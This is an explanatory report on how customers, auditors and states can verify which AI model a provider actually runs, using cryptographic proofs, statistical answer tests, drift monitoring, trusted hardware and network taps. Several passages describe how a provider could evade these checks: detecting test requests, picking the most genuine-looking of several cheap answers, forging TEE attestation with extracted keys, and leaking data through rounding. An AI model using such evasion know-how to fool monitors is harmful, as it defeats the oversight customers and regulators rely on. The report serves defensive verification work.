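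Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it, because a false equation between large tables of numbers almost always fails a random test. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. The hospital can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 50 million. Proof systems for language models use a more complex test of this kind, the sumcheck protocol, which doesn't require the verifier to see the tables.

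The company has to do most of the work, because it must translate every step of the model into exact arithmetic. Steps other than multiplication are especially slow to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a model, 56% to 64% of the proving time for a pass through the model went on softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions.

Until recently, proving a model's output seemed to take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. They also cite zkLLM, from 2024, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. Ong and colleagues multiplied zkLLM's times by 2,000 and concluded that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove.

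That estimate was probably far too high, because one pass can cover many tokens. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's time at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for this model. At that rate, 803 seconds would cover about 2,000 tokens.

The system described in *Sable* is much faster, partly because it uses a better GPU. It takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports some of the slowest times, for the much smaller GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor.

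| System | Model size | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, on a CPU | 0.8 billion | 33 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | just over 1 billion | 80 to 115 milliseconds |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | about 16 to 24 milliseconds |

These systems run on different hardware and prove different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Some published times are not measurements. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, labels its GPU times for GPT-2 as projections.

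At *Sable*'s speed, proofs look practical for the hospital. Suppose its model has 32 billion parameters, and a message with its standing instructions comes to 700 tokens. One proof would take 11 to 17 seconds, and a thousand messages a day would take three to five hours of computing. Short inputs could take longer than this estimate, because part of the work doesn't depend on their length. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. The company could share this fixed work across messages by proving many of them together, but then the hospital would get its proofs later.

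*Sable* fixes every rounding step in advance, so only one answer is correct and the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences. It does not hide the weights, but that doesn't matter if the model is openly available. A company with a secret model would need something like FlashProve, another system from 2026. According to *Sable*, FlashProve hides the weights in 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter the token uses.

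### Checking one path through the network

Checking only a few randomly chosen steps takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that two models with clearly different outputs must also differ in their activations. They call this property trace separation, where a trace is the list of all activations from one run.

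The company puts the trace in a Merkle tree and sends the hospital the root before it knows which steps the hospital will check. The hospital then picks a random neuron, a single unit of the network, in the output layer. The company reveals that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, with proofs that they match the committed trace and the approved model. Suppose two activations, 2 and 3, feed into the neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.1. The result should be 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the check fails if the trace records 0.9. The hospital next picks one of the two neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the patient's message.

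The team found that checking isolated neurons worked badly, because similar models differ mainly in their later layers. A full path always includes those layers and ends at an input the company can't change.

Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. The difference in speed would be much smaller against *Sable* or FlashProve.

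The guarantee is also weaker. In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, the check distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights are very similar, and none of the several methods they used to forge traces reproduced the correct activations. But if a forger alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, checking one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching the change. Checking 1,000 paths would raise that chance to only about 22%. Security against arbitrary forgery in language models remains an open problem, so the method is more useful to a hospital that suspects a cheaper model has been substituted than to one that suspects sabotage.

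### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers that run the same model but return different answers. Each server commits to its full trace, and a referee finds the first step where the traces differ, starting with a comparison at the halfway point. If the traces match there, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee repeats this on the remaining half, so a trace of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons. The referee then recomputes the step where the traces first differ to see which server got it wrong.

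This protocol would suit a dispute between the hospital and the company. If the hospital reran a message and got "emergency" where the company had reported "routine", a regulator could settle the matter without running the model. The protocol guarantees the right verdict if at least one side is honest.

However, the referee compares hashes, and any rounding difference changes a hash. The hashes from two honest servers with different GPUs would differ almost at once, and the referee might reject one server for a harmless difference in the last digit. Both servers would therefore need to compute identically, for example with the special GPU code that He and Thinking Machines Lab describe.

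### Recomputing part of a secret model

If the weights are secret, the company can recompute the output on its own premises, inside a trusted execution environment. Large models often don't fit into one, so AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. It saves the activations at selected boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer.

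Later, the customer picks a block. The protected program loads that block's weights, confirms that the weights and the saved activations match their hashes, and recomputes the block's output from its input. The customer learns only whether the recomputed output agrees with the saved one. The company can't tell in advance which block the customer will pick, and a completely different model would give wrong results in every block, so one check can be enough to expose it.

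Recording slowed two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 4% to 15%. It used up to 3.75 megabytes of storage per request, and each check took between 6 and 27 seconds. At a thousand messages a day, the hospital's service would need less than 4 gigabytes of daily storage.

Low numerical precision is a bigger obstacle. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are so large that a company could alter the activations enough to change the answer and still pass the check. They point out that a company serving live requests rarely has time to work out such an alteration. A company serving a hospital that sends one message every 86 seconds might have enough time. Jin and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But the hospital's board approved a 16-bit model, so it would have to test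 and approve a 32-bit version, which needs twice the memory for its weights.

### Inputs, specification and weights

All of these methods need an exact record of the model's input, including the system prompt and formatting marks that the company's software adds to the patient's message. This mattered when Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older message format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the specification, but its answers may be no worse.

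The specification also has to say which differences are acceptable. When Karvonen and colleagues ran one model with different serving software, the scores differed about as much as when they compressed its working memory to 8 bits. They excluded that software from their main honest group, but another verifier might reasonably have included it. Some services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. To recompute such an output, the verifier would need a record of how the service arrived at each token.

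Recomputing an output also requires access to the model's weights. The hospital can download them, so it can do the checks itself. If the model were secret, the company could give the weights to an auditor, recompute blocks in a protected environment or supply proofs. If the company refused all three, the hospital could examine only the answers.

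## Can an outsider tell from the answers alone?

A customer who sees only text can rarely show that a single answer came from the wrong model, because almost any model could have written it. Over a few hundred answers, however, models show recognisable patterns, and a statistical test can check whether the service's patterns match those of the approved model. Unlike the seed-based checks in Token-DiFR, this test needs nothing from the company except its answers.

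### False alarms and power

Suppose the approved model starts 30% of its answers with "The", and a cheaper model starts 50% that way. The hospital collects 100 answers and raises the alarm if 39 or more start with "The". If the company is honest, the alarm goes off about 3% of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate. If the cheaper model wrote all the answers, the alarm goes off about 99% of the time, which is the test's power.

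If the company sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the expected number of answers starting with "The" rises only from 30 to 32, and the test's chance of detecting the switch falls to about 8%. The hospital could lower its threshold to catch more of these cases, but it would then accuse honest suppliers more often. Collecting more answers would improve this trade-off, but each one costs money.

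Practical tests use more of the text than the first word. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test in which the auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, a function called a kernel counts the positions where they match. The distance between the two samples is the average match within the trusted sample, plus the average match within the service's sample, minus twice the average match between them. If those averages were 12, 11 and 8, the distance would be 12 + 11 − 16 = 7. If the same model wrote both samples, the distance would be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how much distance arises by chance by shuffling the answers between the two samples and recalculating.

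In simulations, a test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. When they applied it to 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024, the answers from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than a completely different model's answers would have.

The kernel also picks up harmless differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that model equality testing flagged one service every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

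One test needs just one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor runs the claimed model 100 times on the same prompt and scores all 101 answers by how high their words stood in the model's ranking of likely next words. If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so its ranks spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model. The test often detected 4-bit compression. For 8-bit versions of two models, it detected the swap only about 5% of the time, averaged over all shares of swapped answers, which is also how often it flags an honest service.

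### Many honest ways to serve one model

Both tests work best when the auditor knows how an honest service would run the model. But honest providers choose different temperatures, add their own default system prompts and apply penalties for repeated words. Each combination produces a different distribution of answers, so a test calibrated on one will wrongly flag honest providers that use another. Raising the threshold enough to allow for all of them may make the test miss real substitution.

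The hospital fixed its settings in the role specification, so it can treat a changed temperature as a departure from the role. A customer who simply buys access to a named model usually doesn't know the settings. For that customer, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the fact that a different setting shifts all the answers slightly, whereas occasional substitution makes a few answers very unusual. Their test has four steps:

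1. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs the answer through a local copy of the claimed model to get each token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position if the claimed model were writing.
2. **Fit a temperature.** The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings their sum closest to zero. This cancels much of the shift that an honest setting causes.
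3. **Count the outliers.** The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** The auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. The threshold is the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, even under the least favourable setting.

Suppose a 30-token answer should have a total surprisal of 30, with a standard deviation of 6. An answer with a total of 33 scores 0.5, which is unremarkable. An answer with a total of 51 scores 3.5 and counts as an outlier. With 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 outliers.

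Answers from a substitute also affect the fitted temperature, so the second step could hide some of the evidence. In one test, replacing 10% of the answers raised the fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57. The method still works because no single temperature can make both the ordinary and the unusual answers look typical.

### What API-TAIL catches and misses

Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that they classed as honest, all running either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They requested short answers with fixed settings and longer answers with each provider's defaults. With 200 requests per audit, no service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

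The test's power, or the probability that it detects cheating, was measured in simulations that mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from a local copy of the claimed model. When a substitute model answered 10% of the 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings.

The other three settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed one. On short answers, power was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on who hosted it. On long answers, power was 0.69 when an outside provider hosted it, but the test never detected the version the developer served. Even when a quarter of 400 answers came from that version, power was only 0.07. Both hosts offered the same release, so their serving settings probably explain much of the difference. The test could therefore fail to detect that a hospital's supplier had quietly reversed an upgrade.

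The older tests did worse under the same calibration. On short answers, neither model equality testing nor the rank-based test had any power to detect one of the main substitutes when it wrote 10% of the answers. The team had adapted both tests to fit the budget of 200 requests, which may have weakened them. But they also tried a version of model equality testing closer to the original on Qwen, and it had zero power even when the substitute wrote 25% of the answers.

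API-TAIL's results depend heavily on which settings the auditor considers legitimate. Removing the five penalty settings from the calibration raised the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service to 26.9%. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the short-answer audits and 99% of the long-answer ones. A failed audit therefore shows that a service's behavior matches none of the settings the auditor allowed for, which could happen even if nobody swapped the model.

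### When the weights are secret

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights because it uses the probability of every possible token at every position. Some services report the 20 most likely tokens, but using only those reduced the power on long Qwen answers from 0.69 to 0.08. The rank-based test also needs the weights, to generate the comparison answers and to score them.

Model equality testing needs only samples, so a customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can get the comparison answers from the official service. Zhang and colleagues did this with unofficial resellers, and the results broadly supported their fingerprint tests. They warn that passing doesn't prove the service is faithful, because the result covers only the answers tested.

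Other methods use questions chosen to separate models more sharply. *KBF* (2026) describes a test built on obscure facts, including ones that a model gets wrong in the same way every time. Across 16 services, the test detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 genuine controls. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes identifying models from one-word answers, since models asked for a random number tend to pick some numbers more often than others.

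Such favourites can change during a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that Gemma's usual "random" digit was 3 in new conversations and 7 in long ones. A test calibrated on new conversations wrongly flagged the genuine model in every long session. A substitute can also be harder to detect in a long conversation, because it picks up the style of the model it replaced. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet halfway through a conversation, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%.

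Resellers have a financial incentive to switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

Tian therefore sends the same conversation to the official model four times at each turn and ranks the reseller's reply against the four official ones. An honest reply will come last one time in five, so one turn is weak evidence. Over four turns, the test detected 81% of substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, at a cost of about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run with official replies two to four days old, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions.

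### Comparing a service with its own past

If the developer is the only seller of a closed model, the customer has no independent copy to compare it with. The customer can still record how the service behaves on the day of approval and check later whether that behaviour has changed.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and requested the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method is cheap and sensitive, but only 23% of the services they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace returned these probabilities.

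A newer method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model's two most likely first words have almost exactly the same probability. Because of rounding, the service's answer to such a prompt varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model is usually enough to break the tie, and the service then gives the same first word every time.

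The team sends each of five such prompts three times. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same word all three times on one prompt, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five. The team monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the vendor Together, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

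The hospital could try this using only the labels. It would need to find messages that the approved model sometimes labels "same day" and sometimes "routine", resend a few of them each day, and investigate if the labels stop varying.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital runs an independent test every day with a false alarm rate of 5%, it has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of at least one false alarm in a month. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a common method, which repeats its test after every new observation without correcting for the repetition, raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another. Sequential tests avoid this problem by limiting the total false alarm rate however often someone checks the results.

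A result of "no change" is also more useful if it comes with an estimate of how large a change could have gone undetected, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports. One overall score isn't enough, because the changes in that paper were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour and an average would have missed them.

Comparing new answers with old ones can't show that the original model was the right one. If the company installed the cheaper model before the hospital recorded its baseline, every later check would pass. The hospital should therefore record the baseline during the approval tests, which at least ties it to the system that the board examined. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because a new GPU or a software update can change the answers too. The hospital needs performance tests to find out whether the changed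 system still sorts patients well enough.

### A provider that expects the test

All of these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that recognises a test can send it to the approved model and use a cheaper one for the rest. Recognising tests may not be difficult. Tian trained a simple classifier that caught 98% of test questions of several common kinds while mistaking 1% of real requests for tests. Questions about obscure facts were much harder to recognise.

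Tests that use ordinary messages are safer, but sending them from a separate test account would still reveal that they are tests. The hospital's service returns only labels, which probably contain too little text for API-TAIL. If the hospital asked for a special connection that returned full answers, the company would know which requests were tests. Realistic messages from fictional patients, sent through the normal portal, would be harder to spot, but the nurses would need to know to ignore them.

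A provider that knows how the auditor scores answers can also generate several with the cheap model and return the one that looks most genuine. In Tian's experiments with open models, choosing the best of eight reduced detection from 90% to 78%. It also made each answer eight times as expensive to generate, which would remove much of the reason to cheat.

Rare substitution is harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong model, as at the start of Anthropic's routing fault, a batch of 200 contains an average of 1.6 answers from that model. Even at its lowest threshold, API-TAIL raises an alarm only if it finds at least six outliers. Testing on busy evenings would help if the company switches models only then. If it switches rarely and at unpredictable times, the hospital is unlikely to detect the switches from the answers with any number of tests it could reasonably afford.

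## What if the verifier cannot trust the chips?

A supplier that rarely switches models can evade any affordable test of its answers. Attestation could still expose the switch if the approved program signed every label with a key created inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But those signatures prove nothing if the supplier can forge the report used to authenticate the key. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can do this cheaply.

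### A genuine key on a false report

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted valid attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment that anyone can buy second-hand, while earlier work had put the equipment cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer whose company uses trusted execution environments (TEEs).

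Anyone with such a key can sign a report with any measurements they choose. According to the same review, the team signed one with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

The attack also defeats attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues didn't extract a key from one. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Someone who can forge that virtual machine's report can pair it with a genuine GPU report from another computer. The team did this, and a language-model application passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

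The hospital's supplier owns the servers and administers their operating systems, so it has the access it needs to extract a key. With one key, it could run the cheaper model and sign reports that list the approved one. A new nonce each morning wouldn't help, because the supplier could sign it with the same key.

Neither chipmaker plans to fix this in existing processors. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on its SEV-SNP technology. Intel also told the researchers that a software update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory.

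Intel (2025) points to a 2021 paper that had already excluded attackers with physical access. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's decision to give up some of the protection in its earlier PC version so that its server chips could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. This tradeoff makes sense for a customer who rents a server in a guarded building and worries about remote administrators, but much less for a verifier when the prover owns the building and can physically reach the chips.

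Newer hardware offers only partial help so far. The 5th generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 have an integrity mode that Intel recommends as a defense against a related physical attack, but Intel also lists both as affected by TEE.fail. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that Intel's next server chip, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027 and has a memory encryption engine. Encryption alone doesn't show that the chip would resist these attacks, because the chips that failed also encrypt their memory.

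### Who vouches for the building?

A forged report can look exactly like a genuine one, so most responses to TEE.fail add information the report lacks about where the processor is and who guards it. In the two versions Chuang and colleagues describe, a verifier either requires proof that the processor is in a secure cloud data centre or accepts only processors on a list of known ones. These checks would reject a key extracted from a machine in someone's garage, but not one extracted from a listed machine.

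Intel has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which an operator signs an identifier for each processor it controls. If the operator suspects an attack and resets the processor, the identifier changes and the old endorsement becomes invalid. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Intel had not released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. This method works today, but someone has to check every processor.

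The review also compares what the three largest cloud providers will sign.

| Cloud service | What the provider vouches for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's standard confidential virtual machines | That the firmware is Google's | Nothing shows that the machine is in a Google building, though Google was reportedly working on this |
| Microsoft Azure | That the machine runs in Azure | The processor's own launch measurement covers Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system |
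| Amazon Nitro | The software and the location, in one signed document | No memory encryption, so the customer relies entirely on Amazon |

This would help the hospital if the company rented its servers from one of these providers. The company's staff could then change the software but not touch the processors, and the cloud provider would have little to gain from a cheaper triage model. If the company owned its data centre, the hospital would be relying on the company's own assurance that nobody had tampered with the processors.

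Between rival states, a cloud provider's assurances are less reliable because its government can overrule it. According to the review, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. They don't order providers to forge attestations, but they show that a provider can be under orders its customers never hear about.

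### A sealed box around the chip

Another option is to block physical access to the AI chip and its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. The circuit can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

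The proposal, usually shortened to FlexHEG, includes a guarantee processor that would sign receipts for work done, whereas an ordinary attestation report only lists what a machine loaded. In the hospital example, a receipt might show that between 18:00 and midnight the chip ran only the approved model and produced 212 labels. The hospital could compare that number with the labels in its queue. If the queue held more, that would suggest a second model had produced the rest.

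Many guarantee processors could also combine their records, so that a government could prove it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. The same hardware could enforce rules by refusing to run work that breaks them. The chip's owner might set those rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them. One possible rule is to block any chip that hasn't installed a firmware update in the past three months.

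How strong the enclosure has to be depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an enclosure that only reveals tampering is enough for checking past work, because an inspector would notice if someone had opened many of them. A promise about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Otherwise, a government could sign an agreement, break the seals a year later and keep using the chips without the guarantee processor.

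The best version would also take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the new chips would displace the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting would be faster. For example, an outside company could replace a server's network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor.

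The hardest requirement is that both sides trust the same chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that this can work between rival states. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of the impurities that make its silicon conduct. This adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

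A hospital and its supplier might accept a chip that independent experts had examined, but a government that suspects its rival of tampering with the factory probably would not.

### One message through a network tap

The alternative is to avoid using any processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap for this purpose. It can expose a later change to the company's traffic records. Suppose a rival state wants to check the data centre where the supplier keeps its servers, and a message from patient 3350 arrives there.

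1. A gateway removes the encryption that protected the message on its journey, and the message enters the tap. The tap overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry hidden information. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which limits what anyone can signal through their timing.
2. The tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups. When the model has chosen a label, the label leaves through the same tap, which hashes it too.
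3. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre sends a copy of the light to the prover, who recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went to the verifier. Both sides note when each hash arrived.
4. The verifier stores the hashes. The prover stores the messages and labels, with an index of which ones each hash covers.
5. Months later, the verifier picks a stored hash at random. The prover looks it up in the index and sends the matching data to a closed facility.
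6. The facility confirms that the data produce the same hash. It then reruns the declared model on the message and compares the labels. The verifier learns whether they match, but not what the patient wrote.

The index has to be precise because the tap divides the traffic without regard to where answers begin and end. If each hash covers 150 packets and two consecutive answers take up 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second.

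The new header values in step 1 have to be random, but one side choosing them alone could use them to send secret messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, putting a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

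Cankaya and colleagues describe this arrangement as placing the root of trust in physics. One common type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other, whatever data it carries. It contains no software or circuits that could hide a back door, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Another simple part, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, so the prover can watch the verifier's line but can't alter it.

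The design still uses processors, but each side has to trust only its own. The verifier's device computes the hashes, and the prover's device passes them on at fixed times to remove hidden signals. The prover uses splitters to check that the hashes are correct, and the verifier uses them to check that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged. A back door in one side's chip would therefore have to get past the other side's equipment.

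Very short outputs need extra care because a verifier could guess them from their hashes. A verifier who sees the hash of a single label could hash "emergency", "same day" and "routine" and see which one matches. Hashing ten labels together leaves only 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, which a computer can try instantly. Hashing 100 labels together leaves about 5 × 10^47, which is far too many to try. Details such as timestamps also make guessing harder, but Cankaya and colleagues recommend not relying on them.

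### Inside the closed facility

The Oxford paper only sketches the closed facility. Cankaya's draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it inside the prover's data centre, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The facility would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would all receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the facility only if they agreed.

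These parties may all lack a trustworthy chip fast enough to run a large model. Each could instead run the model on an ordinary AI chip and use a very simple trusted device to supervise it. The device gives the chip the patient's message but withholds the label that the prover reported, so a sabotaged chip can't just copy that label as its answer.

A check can fail in several ways, and Cankaya treats them differently. If the prover can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the rerun gives another label, the cause could be a technical fault, a false description of the software or a different model, so the two sides have to investigate. If the three systems disagree, no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers a separate investigation.

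Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the facility, and the verifier's equipment would then never handle private data. Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could use zkLLM to generate proofs for about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. One obstacle is that the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

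### Three hundred random checks

The verifier can recheck a random sample of the recorded intervals instead of all of them. If undeclared work affects 1% of the intervals, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad interval. Cankaya's draft gives the figures for other cases.

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one if 1% are bad | Chance if 0.1% are bad |
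|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. A site with a billion recorded intervals needs the same 300 checks as one with a million, provided the same share of intervals is bad.

The calculation assumes that every check of a bad interval exposes the problem, which would often be false for the hospital's labels. Suppose 0.8% of labels come from a smaller model that agrees with the approved one 95% of the time. Only 0.04% of the labels would then differ in a rerun, so 300 checks would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.9996^300) of finding one. Cankaya suggests the prover could also record activation fingerprints, which would usually differ even where the labels agree.

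Even a modest chance of detection can deter a cheat who needs to stay hidden, whom cryptographers call a covert adversary. Cankaya uses Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's rule that cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the supplier would save $100,000 a year by using the smaller model for 1% of its work, and would lose $1 million if caught. Five fully reliable checks a year would give a 4.9% chance of detection and an expected loss of $49,000, so cheating would be profitable. Twenty checks would make it unprofitable by raising the expected loss to $182,000.

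The need for secrecy also puts a covert cheat at a disadvantage that usually falls on the defender. The cheat has to pass every check for as long as the cheating lasts, much as someone guarding a secret has to stop every attack. The hashes also remain valid as analysis improves, so the verifier can challenge old records with new software, and the cheat has to evade methods that nobody has invented yet.

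No number of random checks will stop a government that no longer cares about being caught, such as one that expects to win a war within a year. An enclosure that destroys its chip might stop it, and this is the strongest argument for FlexHEG over network taps.

### Guards, faults and hard drives

The design works only if all data leaving the building passes through the tap. Hidden work leaves no hash while it stays inside, so Cankaya and colleagues mainly aim to stop its results from getting out. A prover could try to send them by radio, along the power lines or as heat. Cankaya therefore proposes that guards or cameras watch everyone who enters and that sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sound. He considers it realistic to keep secret transmissions below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them.

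The prover could leak much more data through the answers themselves. A verifier who checks answers by rerunning the model allows for small rounding differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Recomputing the answers exactly would close this channel. Faking hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

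A network tap also can't detect an undeclared data centre. The Oxford paper doesn't address undeclared data centres, which could defeat the agreement even if every declared site passed every check. FlexHEG has a similar gap, since old or smuggled chips would have no guarantee processor. This matters less for the hospital, because it knows which labels it received and can demand a matching hash for each one.

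Running more checks raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of catching cheating. If one honest check in a thousand fails because of a bug or memory error, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every false alarm as a violation. But if both sides got used to dismissing them, a prover that really cheated could blame a malfunction too. He proposes measuring typical faults before the system goes into use, and agreeing in advance on how much the prover must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Neither he nor the Oxford paper works out that procedure, and negotiating it may be as hard as building the hardware.

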